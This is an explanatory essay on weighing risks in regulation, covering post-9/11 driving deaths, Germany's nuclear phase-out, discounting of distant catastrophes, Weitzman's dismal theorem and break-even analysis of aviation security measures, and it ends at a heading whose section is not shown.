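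This total depends heavily on the baseline. Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 deaths for the last three months of 2001. Economists who controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions found 327 deaths a month over that period, nearly three times as many, and attributed up to 2,300 deaths to the attacks overall. They calculated that extra driving accounts for only about 185 of the 327. Some of the rest may be due to stress making people drive worse, since deaths per mile also rose that autumn, most sharply in the Northeast. Harvard Medical School reports a similar effect from mass shootings, which give people no particular reason to avoid planes. US road deaths rose by 14.3% the day after.

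*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier version of Gigerenzer's study, raises the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole groups. National totals cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Later research partly answers this objection. Road deaths rose more among drivers outside their home state than among those inside it, and driving increased most in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant. But new security checks had also made flying less convenient, so some people may have driven to avoid the queues. The rise in road deaths is well established, and people driving instead of flying probably caused part of it, but it is uncertain how large that part was and how much of it came from fear. Gigerenzer calls his figure an estimate because such a study cannot rule out every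 other explanation.

Fear of one way of travelling does not always send people to a more dangerous one. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fatal crashes fell. Gigerenzer suggests that they did not switch to driving because Spain had less of a car culture than the United States, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. An analyst therefore cannot apply the American figures to another country or another precaution without checking what people would do instead.

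### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In the second case, the German government shut down about half of the country's nuclear capacity within the year after the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and planned to close the rest. Deschenes (2022) describes in *Out of phase* how he and two fellow economists measured the effects. They used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicted each German power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared what happened with a scenario in which the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.

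*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out costs society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier draft estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and benefits of at most $2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives a figure of 19,200 premature deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025). This seems to be a cumulative total, which averages about 1,400 a year over the 14 years since 2011, close to the earlier draft's 1,100.

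The two estimates do not confirm each other as strongly as this suggests. In both, analysts calculate deaths by estimating the added pollution and applying a rate of illness or death per unit of exposure from other research. If that rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The claim that coal replaced much of the nuclear power is firmer because it rests on detailed records of what plants produced, although nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors.

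In Japan, the closures did harm mainly by making electricity more expensive. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and the higher prices led people to use less electricity in very cold weather. The Washington Examiner mentions a study that found that this shutdown killed more people than the accident had. The comparison depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident, since the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. It also counts only deaths from an accident that had already happened, although the shutdown was meant to prevent another one.

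The same difficulty applies to the German study. Deschenes acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors, a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify. Jarvis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. By a rough calculation, if a severe accident would cost €300 billion, closures that cost €3 billion a year break even only if they remove a 1 in 100 yearly chance of one. If it would cost €3 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough. Most people would think 1 in 100 far too high for Germany's reactors, but 1 in 1,000 is harder to dismiss without a good estimate of how often reactors fail.

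A reactor accident may not occur during the period analysts study, so an analyst who compares only the deaths recorded so far will find that the precaution did only harm. Still, counting the dangers a precaution creates corrects a real error in how the public weighs risks. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out, and Deschenes suggests one reason is that people can easily picture an accident but cannot trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

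### Whether spending on regulation costs lives

Some economists go further and argue that expensive rules kill people, whatever hazard they address. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation, explains that complying with rules reduces people's incomes, and people with less money spend less on their own health and safety. Health-health analysis weighs the resulting deaths against the lives a rule saves. It depends on an estimate of how much spending leads to one additional death. A rule that costs more than this per life saved would kill more people than it saved.

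One way to estimate how much lost income leads to one death is to compare death rates among richer and poorer people, but this exaggerates how much money protects health because illness also makes people poor. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, estimated the amount indirectly, by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. Suppose that value is $10 million and people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on their health. A rule that reduces their incomes by $100 million then reduces their health spending by $10 million. If that $10 million would have prevented one death, the rule causes one death.

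| Estimate | Spending that leads to one death |
|---|---|
| Viscusi, 1994 | $30 million to $70 million |
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999 | $15 million |
| Broughel and Viscusi, 2017 | $99.3 million |
| *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, for 2019 | $83.1 million to $133.8 million |

The lowest estimate comes from *The Cost-Per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999), which also accounts for how risky habits vary with income. This weakens the causal claim, because the fact that poorer people smoke more does not show that adding $32 a year to someone's water bill would make them smoke more. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) preferred the indirect method because it avoids confusing illness that causes poverty with poverty that causes illness. Their figure is close to the $108.5 million midpoint in *The Mortality Cost of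 Expenditures*, a later update.

The indirect method avoids that problem by assuming much of what needs to be shown, namely that people cut health spending in proportion when a rule makes them slightly poorer, and that the spending they cut would have saved lives at the expected rate. Money spent on compliance also becomes income for the people who make and install the equipment, some of whom will spend it on their health. Losing a given sum probably harms a poor household more than a rich one, so a single national figure can be misleading.

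The number of deaths the arsenic rule would cause depends heavily on the estimate used. At about $100 million per death, the rule's yearly cost of roughly $200 million would cause about two deaths a year, compared with the 21 to 30 that the EPA expected it to prevent. At $15 million per death, it would cause about 13. Lowering the limit further, from 5 to 3 µg/L, would add $283 million in costs and prevent between 4 and 20 more deaths. This step would still save lives overall at $100 million per death, since it would cause only about three deaths. At $15 million per death, it would cause about 19 and would probably kill more people than it saved.

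The Mercatus Center complains that federal agencies typically leave these deaths out of their analyses, but including them would seldom change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. If the value of a statistical life is about $10 million, a rule that costs $100 million per life saved already costs ten times the value of that benefit, and it fails unless it has other large benefits. Counting the deaths matters more where a statute forbids an agency to weigh lives against money, because it converts the rule's cost from dollars into lives lost. However, the estimate used for that conversion has ranged from $15 million to $134 million, which makes it too unreliable for this purpose.

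### Hidden benefits

All of these side effects count against regulation. Rascoff and Revesz (2002) argue in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that analysts systematically look for a rule's unintended harms and ignore its unintended benefits, or ancillary benefits. For example, a rule that closes coal plants to reduce carbon emissions also reduces soot in the air. In the German study, the extra pollution from coal was a countervailing risk of closing reactors. When a government closes coal plants instead, avoiding that pollution is an ancillary benefit, and an analyst who counts the pollution only in the first case is biased against regulation.

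Rascoff and Revesz add that government procedures make the imbalance worse. If an agency has overlooked both harmful and beneficial side effects of a rule, the rule's opponents have every reason to point out the harmful ones to OIRA or a court, and the agency must then respond. The overlooked benefits get no comparable hearing. Suspicion of this kind of analysis was already common among environmentalists in the 1990s. According to *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, the head of the EPA removed risk from the agency's guiding principles, reportedly at the request of environmental leaders. Many of them thought that centring the agency's work on risk analysis would obstruct regulation.

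Defenders can reply that the method allows analysts to count both kinds of side effect. Rascoff and Revesz propose doing this through ancillary benefit analysis, and the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 directs agencies to consider ancillary benefits as well as countervailing risks. This reply succeeds as a defence of the method, but the objection was largely about how people use it, and an instruction to consider both kinds of side effect does little good if only one side has the money and the motive to look for them.

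### Telling a fair analysis from a one-sided one

Readers can check whether an analysis traces a rule's benefits as far as its harms. An analyst who counts deaths that result when the cost of a rule lowers household incomes should also count indirect benefits, such as the wages people keep because they did not fall ill. An analysis that includes remote harms but counts only the reduction in the target risk as a benefit is of little use for judging whether the rule does more good than harm.

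The same standard of evidence should apply to the dangers a precaution prevents and the dangers it creates, too. It is unfair to demand proof that a chemical causes cancer at low doses and then accept a guess about how many people its replacement will kill. Guesses about how people will change their behaviour need particular scrutiny, because similar events can have opposite effects. Americans drove more after the September 2001 attacks, while Spaniards drove less after the Madrid bombings. Where no one has measured the response, an analyst should give a range and state how large the response would have to be for the precaution to do more harm than good.

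One-sided analyses also tend to compare only two options, the precaution as proposed and no precaution at all. Germany could have closed its coal plants first and its reactors later. That would have delayed the reduction in accident risk but avoided much of the pollution. An analysis that leaves out such an option makes the conflict between the two dangers look harder to avoid than it is.

When a precaution targets a rare disaster, the lack of recent victims should not count as evidence that the precaution has no benefit. The analyst should state how likely the disaster would have to be to justify the harm the precaution causes, as in the calculation of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 for German reactors, and then say what evidence there is about how likely it actually is.

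## Keeping rare catastrophes in the calculation

The break-even figures for German reactors are useful only if the comparison includes the full cost of an accident. Even an analyst who has both a cost and a probability for a disaster can leave out most of its expected cost through steps that would do little harm in an analysis of car crashes. Discounting shrinks losses far in the future, and counting only some people leaves out most of the victims. Models may omit the worst outcomes, and agencies may treat small risks as zero.

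### Distant losses and future people

At a 7% return, $1.2 billion invested now would become about $1 trillion in a century, so an analyst who uses a 7% discount rate treats the two sums as equal. The analyst would therefore advise a government against spending $2 billion today on a measure certain to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 100 years. The table shows the present value of that loss at three common discount rates.

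| Time until a $1 trillion loss | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $508 billion | $744 billion | $820 billion |
| 50 years | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |
| 100 years | $1.2 billion | $52 billion | $138 billion |

The choice of discount rate matters little for a disaster that people expect soon. Using 2% instead of 7% raises the present value of a loss ten years away by a factor of 1.6, but it raises that of a loss a century away by a factor of 120. The rate is therefore much more important in evaluating rules on buried nuclear waste than rules to prevent a pandemic feared within the decade.

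Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over a century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower one. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for the whole period. The $1 trillion loss is then worth either $370 billion or $1.2 billion today, an average of about $185 billion. A constant rate of 1.7% gives the same result, even though the two rates average 4%. Over ten years, the equivalent constant rate is 3.5%. The further ahead the loss lies, the larger the share of the average that comes from the low-rate case, which is why many economists favour rates that decline over time.

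Other critics doubt that discounting makes sense for some losses. Discounting assumes that people can invest a resource and have more of it later. *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023) argues that this assumption fails for irreversible harm, since no return on an investment brings back an extinct species, and that a zero rate may then be necessary. Sunstein and the legal scholar Arden Rowell, whom the paper cites, warn that a zero rate can postpone protection, because if a life saved later counts the same as a life saved now, a government can always justify investing its money and acting later. Delay is still unwise if the disaster could happen before the government acts.

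The British government's standard discount rate is 3.5%, as Cordes notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). It consists of 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% for expected economic growth. Part of the 1.5% allows for the chance that a devastating event will wipe out the returns on every project. Winter and colleagues praise this as a form of caution. The allowance is reasonable for a bridge, which has no value if nobody survives to use it. But it has a perverse effect in an analysis of measures against catastrophe, because the more dangerous officials think the world is, the higher the rate and the less they value preventing a disaster in the distant future.

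An analysis that counts only what living people would pay to reduce their own risks assigns almost no cost to a disaster a century from now, whatever the discount rate, because almost nobody alive today will be alive then. The restriction matters much less for a nearer disaster. Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if a government prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, people already alive in 2025 would gain about 80% of the years of life saved in the United States. Counting only Americans is a more severe restriction for a worldwide disaster, because it leaves out about 96% of the people at risk.

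Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and people disagree about whether that is a further loss. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people were asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than present ones. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people, rather than assume that the loss is overwhelming. That assumption would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future people, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to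 rebuild.

### Extremes left out and risks rounded to zero

A model can leave out a catastrophe, even before future harms are discounted, by giving it a probability of zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Weitzman examined 22 studies that the UN's climate panel had cited in 2007. Each estimated how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. One summary in the panel's report used versions of the estimates that gave no probability to warming above 10°C. From the studies as a group, Weitzman put the chance of such warming at roughly 1%.

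Weitzman then added the greenhouse gases that warming releases from thawing soil, which the studies had left out. In a simple climate formula, eventual warming is 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming causes further warming. Warming of 10°C corresponds to a g of 0.88. The thawing soil adds about 0.067, which brings g to 0.947 and the warming to 22.6°C. Because the divisor is already close to zero, a small error in g can more than double the result. Weitzman called his figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and rounded them to a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

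The climate panel has since narrowed its range. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports a 90% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C, and the damage depends on how this 5% is spread. On a normal bell curve, nearly all of it would lie just above 5°C. On a curve with a fat tail, where extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average, the chance of warming above 10°C could exceed 1%. Bell curves can badly underestimate extremes, as they do for share prices. From 1871 to 2021, the largest monthly rise in the main US share index was about 50%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a maximum of about 16%.

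Agencies can also ignore a small risk on purpose. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assess the environmental effects of new reactors on the assumption that nuclear waste sealed underground would release no radiation. The commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the assessment. The justices held that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Phillips-Robins takes the case to mean that agencies may sometimes treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero, and adds that some agencies routinely ignore risks below a fixed probability.

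Rounding a tiny probability down to zero does no harm when the possible loss is modest. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100 a year. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, the expected loss at the same probability is $1 billion a year, but a threshold based on probability alone treats the two cases identically. Small risks also add up. An agency that ignores ten separate hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, ignores a combined chance of nearly 1 in 100. Many people make the same mistake when they decline to insure against anything that seems unlikely enough.

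### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which the expected loss is infinite because of extreme outcomes, however rare they are. Under those conditions, analysts cannot justify leaving out outcomes beyond any cutoff by saying, as they usually do, that they are too rare to change the answer. Whether the conditions hold depends on how much worse life becomes as people grow poorer and how quickly outcomes become rarer as they become more extreme.

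Economists generally assume that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common formula measures wellbeing as c^(1 − α) / (1 − α), where c is a person's consumption and α, here above 1, measures how strongly people dislike risk. If α is 2, wellbeing is −1/c, so each halving of consumption makes wellbeing twice as negative. As consumption approaches zero, wellbeing falls without limit.

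Analysts estimate the probabilities from limited evidence. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, they have to estimate its width from past observations. When they allow for the possibility that the curve is wider than it looks, their estimate of the chance of extreme outcomes rises, and combining the possible curves produces one with a fat tail. More observations would help, but there are few or none of disasters outside human experience.

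Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version that shows how the two parts interact. Suppose that near zero, the probability of consumption falling to c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected wellbeing multiplies each outcome's wellbeing by its probability and adds up the results. The total is finite only if

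2 + k − α > 0.

When k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5. A fall in consumption to between a quarter and an eighth of today's level is then a quarter as likely as a fall to between a half and a quarter, but about 5.7 times as bad, so it adds about 1.4 times as much to the expected loss. Each further range adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. When k = 2 and α = 2, each further range is an eighth as likely as the one before and only twice as bad, so it adds a quarter as much, and the total soon converges.

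Weitzman's own theorem concerns the value of a little extra consumption in the future, for which the condition is slightly stricter: 1 + k − α must be above zero. Otherwise, the formula implies that people today should give up almost everything to guarantee future generations a small amount more. Weitzman did not recommend this. He made the answer finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, using a number similar to the value of a statistical life, but for the survival of civilisation. The result then depends heavily on this number, which nobody has measured and which Weitzman thought was "presumably very big".

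William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under unusual conditions. The first is that wellbeing must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. On Weitzman's assumption, people should pay that even if the chance of a collision were one in 100 billion billion. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much, so Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

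The tail must also be fat enough, and Nordhaus looked for evidence that it was. Records of the ancient climate put an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, though a fairly high one. In two databases of severe economic collapses, larger falls in consumption were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss. But these databases include only disasters that left a society able to keep records, so they are weak evidence about the even worse collapses that worried Weitzman.

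Nordhaus's third point is more useful to a regulator. The theorem describes how bad the future might be, but a cost-benefit analysis estimates how much a particular measure would improve it. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect the choice between measures, however terrible they were.

In practice, the two economists did not end up far apart. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes are sometimes very important even when the expected loss is finite, and described a way to check when they are. Suppose officials are deciding how far buildings must be from a fault line. They first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year and find that buildings should be 100 metres away. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and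 so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can safely ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, they should report that the answer depends on the cutoff.

### Posner's particle collider

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can include a catastrophe once an analyst puts a finite price on it. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, did this in *Catastrophe* (2004) for a risk that some scientists had suggested. They thought a particle collider might, with a tiny probability, create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could collapse the Earth into a small, extremely dense sphere. According to Phillips-Robins, Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. This is less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time, far below the usual value of a statistical life.

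Even with this low price, a tiny probability can matter. If running the collider adds a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year, the expected cost is $60 million a year. The scientific benefits would have to exceed the cost of building and running the machine by at least that much. At 1 in a billion, the expected cost is $600,000 a year, which would hardly affect the decision. The result therefore depends heavily on the physicists' estimate of the odds, and the method does not automatically rule out the collider.

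The worry is that anyone could block a project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Phillips-Robins explains why it is hard to escape. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. After enough such steps, the preferred option is almost certain to fail, and it is hard to say which step was the mistake.

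Analysts know roughly what measures of a given kind usually achieve, so they have reason to doubt an estimate that a policy will save billions of lives, though an estimate of ten would be believable. If they assign low enough probabilities to claims of larger benefits, the largest claims stop dominating the calculation. Phillips-Robins recommends starting with the numbers but also requiring a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on a very small chance of a very large effect. This requirement helps officials resist invented dangers, but it also lets them dismiss a real one that sounds far-fetched.

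### How much prevention standard values justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, are fairly likely, so their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. They argue that governments would spend much more on preventing these catastrophes if they valued lives as they already do for road safety. For the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for artificial intelligence, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17% over the century and 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

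Their proposed measures include vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a national system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety. The table shows their calculation for the United States.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of the measures over ten years | less than $400 billion |
| Assumed fall in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
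| Fall in each American's chance of dying, if 5 in 9 people die | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per statistical life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Part of this that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion |

Most of these choices work against their conclusion. They use the lowest value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's range and the higher of OIRA's two standard discount rates, and they assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits come only at the end. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% rate and a fall of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

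The weakest figure is the fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That explains what the number means but provides little evidence for it, and they concede that a full defence would take more space. The measures would still pay for themselves if they prevented a catastrophe in only about 1 world in 1,600, but at 1 in 5,000 the benefits would be worth only about a third of the cost. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their proposals on nuclear risk.

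The estimates of the danger are uncertain too. No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, and Shulman and Thornley call the figures for AI the most speculative. They note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of the questions changed only slightly. An agency that relied on such figures would have to defend them to OIRA and probably in court.

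Their case is much stronger for pandemics. They estimate that more than nine-tenths of the money would go to biological defences. They argue that these would be worthwhile even if they only prevented pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19, so an official could accept the argument without believing any forecast about the end of civilisation. Economists estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost. Pandemics on that scale have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent about one in five.

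Economists have also questioned whether standard values work for disasters on this scale. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. People would pay much more than this value suggests to avoid a high probability of death, so the calculation may understate the benefits of prevention. However, Martin (2015), in work with the economist Robert Pindyck, argues that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Ten measures that each cost 11% of national income might all pass separate tests, but together they would cost more than the entire national income. This is a serious problem for very expensive measures, but Shulman and Thornley's proposals would cost about $40 billion a year, well under 1% of US national income.

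### Two versions of Circular A-4

How much a distant catastrophe counts in an official US analysis depends largely on Circular A-4, which the budget office issued in 2003 and revised in November 2023 under President Joe Biden. The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for catastrophes.

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discount rates | 3% and 7% | 2% for effects up to 2079 |
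| Effects on later generations | Agencies may add a test at a lower rate | Rates fall in steps to 1.1% by 2164 |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral by default | Averse to risk |
| Effects on people abroad | Separate from the main analysis | Part of the main analysis in some cases |
| Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | $1.2 billion to $52 billion | about $150 billion |

OMB (2023), the White House budget office, based the 2% rate on the average inflation-adjusted return on US government bonds over the previous 30 years. For later decades it simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates and averaged the results, which produces falling rates for the same reason as in the example of 1% and 7%. The choice of rate matters more the further away a loss is. A $1 trillion loss 150 years away is worth about $79 billion today under the 2023 schedule and $39 million at 7%.

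The change in attitude to risk also gives large losses more weight. An analyst who is neutral about risk values a 1% chance of losing half of all income at 0.5% of income. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the 2023 version set the strength of risk aversion, α in the formula for wellbeing, at 1.4. At that value, people would give up about 0.8% of their income to avoid the same risk. To avoid a 1% chance of losing nine-tenths of all income, they would give up about 3.7%, about four times the risk-neutral value.

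The budget office's guidance gave catastrophes little direct attention. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding an explicit discussion of them to the 2003 version. A footnote in the office's April 2023 draft encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter and colleagues welcomed the footnote but wanted the office to state that even very unlikely catastrophes count among a rule's important effects.

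The lower rates also had critics. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the government, thought even 2% might be too low, because central banks had held interest rates down for part of the 30 years. He preferred a standard rate of 3%, with tests at 2% and at 4% or 5%, and warned that a schedule of falling rates depends heavily on its assumptions.

The 2023 version applied to new proposals from March 2024 until February 2025, when the budget office under President Donald Trump withdrew it and restored the 2003 version. Shulman and Thornley's measures would pass under either version, because the two expect the benefits within ten years and already use the 7% rate in their calculation. A $100 billion measure certain to prevent a $1 trillion loss a century from now would have passed at the 2023 rates but fails at both of the standard rates agencies now use.

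## Deciding when no probability can be given

A lower discount rate does not help an analyst who cannot say how likely a disaster is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks what regulators should do in that case. Under ordinary risk, analysts can give each outcome a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under bounded uncertainty, they can give only a range, such as 1% to 10%. Under deep uncertainty, they can name the possible outcomes but cannot defend any probability for them. Sunstein calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921.

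Some economists deny that deep uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that people behave as if they gave every event a probability, which an observer can infer from their choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not show that the dogs know the odds. An official can always produce a number when pressed, but it should guide a decision only if enough evidence supports it.

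Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not help either. If the possible outcomes are "disaster" and "no disaster", this method puts the chance of disaster at 50%. If an analyst splits "disaster" into "large disaster" and "small disaster", the chance rises to 67%, even though there is no new evidence.

Sunstein concedes that pure deep uncertainty is rare in regulation, at least over long periods. Experts can usually agree on a range, even a wide one, which is often enough for a decision.

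### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis asks how large or how likely a benefit would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. For a rule against a disaster, the formula is the one behind the figures for German reactors:

required fall in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss

A measure that costs $10 million a year and guards against a $10 billion loss must lower the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to justify its cost. Suppose experts agree only that the chance is between 1% and 5%, and that the measure would halve it. The measure would then lower the chance by 0.5 to 2.5 points, so it would pass throughout that range. If it cost $300 million a year, it would need to lower the chance by 3 points and would fail throughout the range. At $100 million it would need to lower the chance by 1 point, and the range would be too wide to tell whether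 it passes.

Security on American airliners after September 2001 is a good test of the method, because nobody can say how often terrorists will try to seize a plane. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, examined three defences against hijackers who want to crash an airliner into a building. These were a light barrier that the crew closes across the aisle whenever the cockpit door opens, armed pilots, and the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights.

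Stewart, an engineer, and Mueller, a political scientist, first estimated the loss. The September 2001 attacks cost up to $200 billion, mostly because of the two planes that hit the World Trade Center, so they took $100 billion as the most damage one plane could do. An attack like the one on the Pentagon might cost $10 billion, and they settled on an estimate of $50 billion.

Stewart and Mueller then estimated what each defence adds to the others. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding stops 10% of the hijackers who reach it, which lets 31% onto the plane. Passengers, crew, police officers and the hardened cockpit door stop most of those, so about 6.6% of attempts succeed. A second barrier that stops three-quarters of these would stop another 5% of all attempts. Air marshals would stop nearly every hijacker they met, but they were assumed to be on only one hijacked flight in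 ten. Adding them would therefore stop less than 1% of attempts.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Required fall in yearly probability | Share of attempts prevented | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier | $13.5 million | 0.027 points | 5% | one every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 0.044 points | 2% | one every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 2.4 points | 1% | 2.4 every year |

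The marshals do badly in a comparison of costs and benefits, even though nobody knows the true rate of attempts. The figure of 2.4 attempts a year somewhat understates their value because it includes attempts that other defences would stop. If marshals are on one hijacked flight in ten, they break even when one hijacking every four years would get past all the other defences. That is still far more than anyone has observed. By the time of the study, marshals had made several dozen arrests, none related to terrorism. They may have deterred some attackers, but they are on too small a share of flights for this effect to be large.

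Hardened cockpit doors do much better. In a 2008 study quoted in the Boing Boing post *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated that the doors reduced the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year. If an attack caused a loss of $50 billion, the doors would break even at about one attempt every 200 years.

All these results depend on guesses about how well each defence works, which Stewart and Mueller admit are subjective. They also assume that the defences work independently, although passengers might hesitate to fight back if they thought a marshal was on board. But modest errors would not close the gap between the measures. Even if marshals prevented 2% of attempts and the loss were $100 billion, they would be worth their cost only if there were more than one attempt every two years.

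### When the assumed loss is too large

An official who wants to keep the marshals can get a more favourable result by assuming a larger loss. If another hijacking might lead to a war that cost $12 trillion, one attempt a century would justify the whole programme. At the $600 trillion that Posner put on human extinction, a measure costing $1.2 billion a year would need to lower the yearly chance of extinction by only 2 in a million. Nobody could show that it didn't. If the loss is infinite, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, the required reduction is zero and every measure passes.

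Comparing measures that guard against the same disaster avoids part of this problem, because the size of the loss cancels out. The marshals cost about 89 times as much as the second barrier and prevent a fifth as many attempts, so they need roughly 440 times as many attempts to break even, whatever a hijacking would cost. Analysts can also estimate what the last part of a budget achieves. Stewart and Mueller considered a plan with second barriers, twice the spending on armed pilots and a quarter of the spending on marshals. Restoring the other $900 million for marshals would prevent only about 0.1% more attempts. If a hijacking would cost $50 billion, that spending would break even only with about 18 attempts a year.

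Officials may still prefer the marshals because they give the risk of disaster more weight than its average loss implies. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, cite an earlier result that a very risk-averse official would be 48% likely to keep the marshals even if the chance of an attack were 1% a year. They add that few, if any, other government agencies are that averse to risk. Congress ordered the cheap barrier for new airliners in 2018, but the Federal Aviation Administration took five years to publish its rule (Federal Register, 2023). The agency put the cost at $20 million to $29 million a year. The barrier would cover that cost if it cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack by about 0.05 percentage points.

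### Two break-even figures for body scanners

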